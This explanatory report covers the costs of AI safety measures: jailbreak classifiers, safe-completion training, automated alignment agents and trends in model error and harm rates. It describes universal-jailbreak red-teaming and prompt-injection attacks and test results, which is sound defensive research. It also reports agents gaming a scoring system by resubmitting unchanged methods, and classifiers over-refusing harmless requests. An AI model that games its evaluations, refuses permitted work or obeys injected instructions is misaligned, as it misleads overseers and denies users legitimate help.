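Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published measurements of both harmful outputs and needless refusals for several generations of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, which is meant to withhold detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples from it. One classifier then checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

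Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for most harmful requests in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody obtained detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the requests on Claude's website, too many for a usable product.

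For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of ordinary conversations. This version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

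Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack like those in the test, the classifiers would stop 81 more attacks per million conversations and refuse about 3,700 more harmless conversations, or about 46 for each additional attack stopped. Refusals increased more noticeably on questions about chemistry. When the team used the same method with the prototype's rules, which cover all four kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

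Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the attackers' prompts to measure what each layer of the prototype contributed. Harmful answers got through 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first classifier cut the rate by 12 percentage points and the second by only 1.5. Proportional returns fell only a little, from 86% of the remaining failures to 75%.

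In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then compared four designs. The "last generation" design checks prompts and answers separately. An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes disguised harm easier to recognise. In the two-stage design, a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a more accurate one. The production design replaces this first classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on signals the guarded model already produces while writing its answer.

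| Design | Computing cost, last generation = 100 | Serious weaknesses found by attackers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The two-stage design needed 81% less computation than the exchange classifier and had almost the same rates of weaknesses and refusals.

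Part of the saving comes from checking most traffic only once. If the first classifier costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *q* of the traffic reaches the second, the average cost is:

*c*₁ + *qc*₂

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, so with *q* at 10% the pair uses 1.3 units instead of the 3 needed to run the second classifier on everything. Newer models and better software also reduced compute, since the updated second classifier alone used a third as much as the old exchange classifier. The probe then cut the compute for the first check to almost nothing. If the last generation added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the production design would add less than 1%.

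The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast these two rates, but they come from different tests of different classifiers. When they compared classifiers themselves, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the production design refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

The fall in computing cost is well established, but the improvement in protection is not, because the tests found too few weaknesses to rank the designs. One discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the 1.9 measured for the last generation. The guarded model and the payments to attackers also changed between tests.

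### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker who receives a refusal tries something else, so a classifier's score on a fixed set of attacks shows only how well it handles those attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage design that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The production design withstood about 1,700 hours of attempts, but attackers have far more time than that once a product is on sale.

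The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, measured attackers' effort by timing how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. The later system took 40 times as long, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

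A 40-fold increase in the effort needed for an attack does not mean 40 times fewer harmful answers. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not an organised group, which can then share what it finds. The comparison also covers only two systems and one kind of misuse, and safeguards still differ between companies. It shows that developers can quickly make attacks much harder, but not what that cost them or whether the next 40-fold increase would cost more.

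### Rewarding safe partial help

Developers can also improve the trade-off by changing how the model responds to doubtful requests. Refusal training teaches the model either to comply fully or to decline, depending on what the user seems to want. This works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes, because complying may give dangerous detail and refusing turns away people with good reasons to ask.

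OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its answer instead, a method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call safe-completion training. If someone asks how car thieves operate, the policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but no usable instructions. The model first learns from examples of full answers, partial answers and refusals that offer an alternative. In the next stage of training, each answer earns a reward:

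*r* = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting something useful. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. With invented scores, a bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, a borderline answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The reward therefore encourages the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe.

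To isolate the effect of safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues gave two versions of a smaller model the same amount of safety training and varied only the method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Among the safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use requests, and by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious ones.

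The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to the scale, which awards 1 point for a bare refusal, 2 for safety advice and 3 for a concrete alternative. A model can gain a point or two by declining more constructively. The smaller gains on harmless and dual-use requests are better evidence that users with legitimate questions got more help.

People who did not know which model had written which answer broadly agreed with the automatic grades. OpenAI had three to five reviewers compare the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them its safety policy:

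| Models compared | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

The difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking cannot be credited to the training method alone, because GPT-5 is also a newer and more capable model. In the controlled pair, which is a cleaner test of the method, the share of unsafe answers fell from 13% to 10% while helpfulness rose, so the method improved the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

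The remaining failures also became less severe. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe. Automatic grading found a small regression on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably minor. Failure rates don't measure this change in severity, although halving the harm done by each failure reduces total harm as much as halving the number of failures.

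*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model while it answers, so that the model still declines the same requests but adds an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### The cost of finding a repair

Classifiers and safe-completion training took teams of specialists to develop. If AI systems could find such fixes themselves, the labour cost of each one might fall sharply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an early system that did this, reducing failures such as flattery and political bias with little human involvement. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment in which AI agents worked on ten faults, including deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and claims that a source does not support.

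For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

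(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The agents succeeded on all ten faults. The top-scoring methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

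An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one idea from a researcher. Neither figure includes the cost of the graphics processors or of building and checking the tests.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The automated result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. The experiment shows that trying many repairs has become cheap, but it doesn't show that an AI agent would beat a researcher given the same chance to experiment.

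The repairs had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The experiment's safety check rejected only losses large enough to be statistically clear, which meant more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain all ten. The measurements therefore support the claim that the repairs "largely" preserved the models' abilities, which is weaker than the statement in Anthropic's summary that they did not degrade them. The original version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, uses "largely" at the start but omits it when reporting the results. The revised version includes it in both places.

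Repairs also failed to carry over to other tests when the agents worked with only one. In one run, they closed 71% of the gap on a test of whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input. On two other tests of the same fault, the repair closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. A developer who relied on one fixed test could therefore pay for a series of apparent improvements that users would never notice.

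### Refusals as the cheapest repair

In two longer runs, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on ten kinds of harm at once, using models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An automatic auditor held several hundred difficult conversations with each version and graded the answers. A score of 20 means, for example, that a repair closed about a fifth of the gap on all ten. The best accepted scores rose as follows:

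| Time spent | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The agents achieved half of the week's improvement on the smaller model in the first two hours. Progress on the larger model was slower at first, and none of the last 112 attempts beat the best earlier result. Returns diminished in both runs, though at very different points.

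The main conflict was between reducing harm and remaining helpful. The agents could have reduced harm further by making the models refuse more, but the researchers rejected any repair that measurably increased refusals of harmless requests. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. One rejected version scored 48.0, more than twice the best accepted score. On a scale where 1 means no needless refusals and 10 means refusing a plainly harmless request, its average rating was 1.87, compared with 1.05 for the accepted version and 1.01 for the original model. Conflicts among the ten kinds of harm were common but mostly small. On the smaller model, 116 of the 340 scored versions improved on all ten, while 135 did worse than the original model at withholding dangerous help.

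Higher test scores also did not always mean safer behaviour in conversation. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited repairs from different points in the ranking, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer:

| Repair | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
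| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: the tests may have stopped measuring anything the audit could detect, the small models may have reached their limit, or each further gain may require a proportional improvement in the test score. With four repairs for each fault, the data are not enough to tell which is right.

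Cheap search helps only with faults that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on less measurable problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Even when the tests were clear, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a second AI system had to read the agents' work to find them.

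The closest test to a real product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, agents based on a somewhat less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, raised the early version's score on the ten faults to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The repair used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. But the released model's training had to cover far more than these ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repair would last through the extensive training on other tasks that a deployed model would receive in its next updates.

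## What developers report from release to release

Developers usually change many things between two models and publish only the combined result, in system cards and launch announcements. Unlike experiments that isolate one method, these results rarely show which change caused a difference. But they come from models that many people use, and a series of them can show whether progress has slowed.

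OpenAI has published enough figures on factual errors to track them from release to release. Other developers' reports can be harder to use. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, but this ranking doesn't show how much the model improved.

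### Reported gains in factual accuracy

In August 2026, OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of challenging prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second comes from conversations where users flagged an earlier model's factual error. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, which OpenAI calls "high stakes". Earlier and later announcements often give results for only one or two of these sets.

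The table collects the published results. "Instant" models answer quickly, and "Thinking" models reason before answering. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used the name "Sol" for a larger model and "Luna" for a smaller, cheaper one. The figures for the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models come from the news site Aigazine, and the July result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The two September results come from Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) and BusinessToday's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance*. OpenAI announced the others itself.

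| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Unit | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Similar to real conversations | Claims | 1.1% to 1.5% (+36%) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Thinking | Similar to real conversations | Responses | 7.3% to 8.8% (+21%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Similar to real conversations | Claims | 1.5% to 0.8% (−47%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Similar to real conversations | Responses | 8.8% to 5.8% (−34%) |
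| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High stakes | Claims | −52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged by users | Claims | −37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | Responses | "Slightly fewer" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Claims and responses | About −60% on each set |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Claims and responses | Over −60% on high stakes, about −30% on the others |
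| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | Not stated | About −50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Deliberately difficult | Not stated | 11.4% to 7.7% (−32%) |

GPT-5.1 Thinking had a higher error rate than GPT-5 Thinking, so part of GPT-5.2's improvement only reversed that increase. GPT-5.2's claim error rate was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's. These figures are approximate because rounding matters at such low rates. GPT-5.2's published rate of 0.8% could stand for anything from 0.75% to 0.85%. With the same uncertainty in GPT-5's rate, the reduction from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from 19% to 35%.

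Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the response error rate fell less than the claim error rate. The two reductions would have been almost equal if the number of claims per answer had stayed the same and the errors had been independent. GPT-5.2 may have written longer answers, or its errors may have been spread over more responses. The two rates may also define errors differently, since Aigazine describes the response figures as counts of "major" errors.

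*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) gives a larger figure than 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, citing OpenAI's measurement that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. Shorter answers could explain the difference between the two figures. On a set of health questions, OpenAI found that Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 21% fewer than those of GPT-5.5 Instant. If the number of claims per answer also fell by 21% and errors were rare, a 60% reduction in the claim error rate would lower the response error rate by 68%. The close match may be a coincidence, because OpenAI measured the answer lengths on different prompts.

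### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

On high-stakes prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than the model before it, and GPT-5.6 Sol then cut errors by roughly 60%. It is tempting to multiply what remained after each step. This gives 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19, or an 81% reduction in two releases. If *e*₀, *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the three models in order, the calculation is:

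*e*₂/*e*₀ = (*e*₁/*e*₀) × (*e*₂/*e*₁)

The result is correct only if *e*₁, the error rate of GPT-5.5 Instant, is the same number in both fractions. OpenAI updated that model twice before August and compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, so the two fractions may use error rates from different versions. The company may also have changed the prompts or the grader in between. Published scores can change too. In September, OpenAI corrected the health scores in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its most capable public model, because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration.

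The choice of baseline can matter more than the new model. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, a reasoning model. In August, it reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer errors than a model designed to answer quickly. The measured improvement also depends on the prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna's improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant was about twice as large on high-stakes prompts as on the other two sets.

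A test built from an older model's failures overstates a newer model's improvement, and multiplying results from several such tests overstates it further. Suppose three successive models each answer 10% of ordinary prompts wrongly, and their failures are independent. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model gets every prompt wrong and the second gets only 10% wrong, an apparent reduction of 90%. The developer then builds a new test from the second model's failures, and the third model also appears to be 90% better. Multiplying the two results gives an apparent reduction of 99%, but users get as many wrong answers as before.

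OpenAI's July results show a sign of this effect. For conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, the company recorded whether a response repeated that error and whether it contained any factual error at all. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall, so some of its answers evidently avoided the flagged error but contained another.

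A real improvement on difficult prompts can also be proportionally smaller in ordinary use. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's prompts are difficult, and the model gets 20% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 1.95%. If an update halves the errors on difficult prompts and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 1.45%, a relative reduction of 26%. A developer that tested only the difficult prompts would report a 50% reduction.

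### Whether relative gains are shrinking

The closest comparisons come from ChatGPT's default models, because OpenAI tested two successive replacements on similar kinds of prompts. The reported reduction on flagged conversations was 37.3% in May 2026 and roughly 60% in August, while the reduction on high-stakes prompts rose from 52.5% to roughly 60%. The second reduction was larger in both cases, which would be unexpected if proportional returns were diminishing quickly.

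OpenAI changed the kind of model as well as its training, which weakens this evidence. In August, it replaced a fast default model with a more capable one that lets paying users choose how much computation to use for each answer. Part of the reduction may therefore come from more computation per answer. Developers can keep relative gains high this way, but each gain takes more computation.

Reductions for the Sol models were slight in July, about half for GPT-6 Sol and about a third for GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol only seven days after GPT-6 Sol, but the release dates do not show how long the company worked on either model. An outside test, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), found a smaller change between the two. The hallucination rate on the firm's own questions fell from 60% to 54%, a relative reduction of 10%, while the share of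 correct answers rose by 8 points.

Absolute gains depend on how hard the prompts are, so they do not settle the question either. GPT-5.2 cut the claim error rate by 0.7 percentage points and GPT-6.1 Sol cut it by 3.7 points, but GPT-5.2's relative improvement was larger. GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on deliberately difficult prompts, which left more errors to remove.

Progress has been too uneven to fit a curve. An update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29 raised its error rates on all six of OpenAI's factual measures, though the rates stayed below those of GPT-5.6 Luna (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026). The published figures show no clear decline in relative gains, but they cannot rule out diminishing returns, since a developer may have spent far more on the latest reduction than on the one before.

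### Harmful outputs did not follow the same path

The August system card offers a direct contrast, because OpenAI tested the same new model for harmful outputs and found hardly any improvement. It also published scores for four earlier versions on the same prompts, which makes this a fairer series than the one for factual errors. The table converts the scores into the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies:

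| Type of request | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 9.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Nonviolent crime | 6.6% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Extremism | 5.7% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Hate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 15.4% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gore | 18.8% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 17.3% | 23.5% |
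| Sexual content | 11.2% | 16.4% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.8% | 17.1% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| Simple average | 10.1% | 13.7% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the June update it replaced on gore and sexual content, and its failure rate for sexual content nearly tripled. The differences in the other six categories were not statistically significant. OpenAI tested the model alone, but the product has another safeguard against graphic erotic content, so users should see fewer of these failures than the table shows.

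Some of these tests look too small to detect much. The published extremism scores are consistent with a test of 53 prompts, of which GPT-5.6 Sol failed five and the June update failed three. The hate scores are consistent with a test of 57 prompts. With so few prompts, two extra failures can look like a large regression.

The overall direction of the changes is more informative than the result in any single category. Including tests with images and simulated conversations, OpenAI compared the two models in 15 categories, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in 13. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would fall about one time in 270. The categories overlap, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern still suggests a small general decline.

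In simulated conversations, where a second model played the user over many turns, performance declined most on self-harm. The share of replies that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, still lower than the 18.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users. That trial may have been a better guide to ordinary use than a test with deliberately difficult users. It may also have contained too few conversations about self-harm to show a difference.

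The average failure rate in the table fell by 42% from GPT-5.3 Instant to the June update, but not steadily. GPT-5.5 Instant began with a higher rate than its predecessor, mostly because it failed more often on gore. OpenAI's May update to the released model then removed more than half of the failures, the largest reduction in the series. The June update, the last step in the table, left the average unchanged. It halved the failures on self-harm, but those on sexual content involving minors rose from 0.9% to 6.1%.

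### Forecasts for ordinary use

The challenging prompts exaggerate how common these failures are. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI simulates a release before it happens:

1. It takes a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data for this purpose.
2. It removes the last reply from each conversation and has the new model write another.
3. An automatic grader labels the new replies that break OpenAI's policies.
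4. The company repeats the procedure with the old model and compares the two rates, so that faults in the simulation affect both.

OpenAI forecast that the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5. It expected harassment violations in about 0.0086% of replies. The only two forecast changes that passed the company's significance test were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and a fall in disallowed answers on mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. But the test was lenient enough that about one comparison in ten would pass by chance if nothing had changed, and OpenAI did not correct for the number of comparisons.

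The forecast of 0.07% is less than a hundredth of the 8.6% that the August version scored on challenging sexual prompts. The two rates are compatible because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex. But the estimated cost of preventing each harmful reply depends heavily on which rate is used. Halving 0.07% prevents 35 harmful replies per 100,000, while halving 8.6% would appear to prevent 4,300.

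When OpenAI used the simulation to reproduce the old model's known rates, the results were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and by more for rare behaviours. The company could therefore fail to detect a 10% drop in failures in a new model. The simulation also replaces only the last reply, so it misses conversations that would have gone differently under the new model.

### A limit, the wrong test or different priorities

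Later results are evidence that a technical limit did not cause the scores to stop improving in August. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests, and was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. A developer that had reached a limit could reduce harmful answers only by refusing more often, but OpenAI reported improvement on both.

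OpenAI's tests of prompt injection also show continued progress. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that the model will follow them instead of the user's. The July card includes one version of this test in which the attacks arrived through search results and other tools. They succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1, 43.2% against GPT-5.2, 30.3% against GPT-5.4 and 9.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, for successive relative reductions of 25%, 30% and 70%. The last reduction covers two releases because GPT-5.5 is not included, but it still averages about 45% per release, more than either earlier reduction.

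On a newer test with automated attackers, the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The score increased by less than 4 points, but the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 94%. OpenAI had trained Astra against similar automated attackers, so the model may resist unfamiliar attacks less well. The company has since retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass almost every item.

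A flat score can also come from a test that no longer measures improvement. OpenAI uses HealthBench to grade health answers for quality and safety, and HealthBench Professional to grade answers for clinicians. The same models gave these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 | 39.6 |
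| GPT-5.2 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 57.0 | 60.5 |

Scores on HealthBench did not improve across six models. On the professional version, the last model made the largest gain in the table, closing 18% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Returns would appear to have vanished if HealthBench were the only test. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", where disagreements in the grading hide further progress, even though the best score is far below 100.

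This explanation fits the harm scores less well. The model still failed often on the challenging prompts, and scores on the same prompts had improved greatly in May, so a further improvement in August could have shown up too.

A change in priorities fits the August results better. OpenAI tuned the new default models for direct, accurate answers and gave them extra safety training for users it believes are under 18. On separate tests of its rules for teenagers, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate fell from 36.5% to 19.2% for eating disorders and from 27.5% to 13.5% for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. The model also improved slightly on gore and sexual content, the two categories in which it became worse for adults. OpenAI did not find the differences on the teenage tests statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. But Astra then improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six teenage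 categories, after OpenAI made the extra safety training part of its main post-training.

If this explanation is right, flat harm scores reflect where OpenAI chose to spend its effort, and perhaps how many failures it would accept in one area to improve another. They do not show that further reductions were impossible or even expensive. OpenAI has more reason to work on factual accuracy, since nearly every user benefits from correct answers, while a stricter rule on gore makes the product less useful to some adults.

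### The falling price of a given accuracy

The cost of matching an earlier improvement can fall quickly, even when the next improvement is expensive. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Luna, at higher effort settings, matched the factual accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of flagged conversations at about one-hundredth of the cost. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol less than three months earlier.

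Token prices account for much of this fall. The launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the technology news site SiliconANGLE, and those of the GPT-6 models from BusinessToday's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. OpenAI later offered GPT-5.6 Sol at a promotional price, which was twice that of GPT-6 Sol. The last column gives the price of an answer that uses 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output:

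| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, launch price | $5.00 | $30.00 | 3.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4.00 | $20.00 | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 6 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | 1.2 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.06 cents |

GPT-6 Luna costs one-fortieth as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol at Sol's promotional price, and about one-sixtieth as much at its launch price. Luna must also have used fewer tokens or made more use of cached input to reach one-hundredth of Sol's cost. Cached input is text that the system has already processed and can reuse at a discount.

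OpenAI attributes part of the price cut to better caching and to running its models more efficiently. It also trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to those behind Astra, so work on the most expensive model improved the cheaper ones. This spreads development costs over many more answers. However, prices are an imperfect measure of a developer's costs, because a company may also cut prices to win customers.

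Although each level of accuracy becomes cheaper over time, returns diminish steeply for customers choosing among the models on sale at any one time. GPT-6 Sol came close to Astra's reliability on the same test, but Astra's tokens cost five times as much. A customer who wants the last small reduction in errors must pay for the larger model on every answer, including the easy ones.

A firm can spend the savings on further improvement. In the example, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price with GPT-6 Luna saves 2.34 cents per answer, which almost covers a web search at the 2.5 cents used earlier. On the same budget, the firm could therefore add a search to nearly every answer. If the search halved the error rate on those answers, the firm would get that reduction without spending more.

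Sometimes a new model is both more accurate and cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task in its general index fell from $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol to $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol, in the same week that the hallucination rate fell. The marginal cost is then negative, excluding the cost of developing the new model. The tasks in the index are more varied than factual questions, so the saving on factual questions could be different.

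A match on one test also does not show that two models are equally accurate. OpenAI's result covers only conversations that users flagged. A small model can store fewer facts, so GPT-6 Luna may do worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on obscure subjects that seldom appear in those conversations.

### Disclosed labour and computing power

Developers disclose much less about what they spend. The oldest figures are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI reported spending about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but did not say how many people took part. According to a 2022 paper, OpenAI used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation to post-train InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, compared with 3,640 to pre-train GPT-3, the model it was built on. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a thousand trillion calculations per second. Post-training took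 less than 2% as much computation as pre-training. OpenAI has since added extensive training in reasoning, so the share may be very different today.

The most specific recent figure comes from OpenAI, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. The hours are measured in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to run the search. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU hour, it would cost about $1 million, not counting the staff who designed it and fixed the problems it found.

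OpenAI did not say how many weaknesses it found for this sum. The computing cost per repair would be about $10,000 if the search led to 100 repairs, and $100,000 if it led to 10. The company plans to continue such searches for as long as the models are in use, so the cost would recur.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Because the company counts potentially harmful activity, the tenfold increase may include many false alarms and does not show a tenfold reduction in harm.

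With Astra, OpenAI added a system that monitors for harmful actions whenever the model uses tools. The company calls the computing cost "significant" but gives no amount. It did give a figure for its researchers' use of coding agents, which exceeded $600 a day for the median researcher at the prices customers pay, according to Help Net Security, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. That figure covers all kinds of research, and outsiders can't tell how much of it went towards reducing errors.

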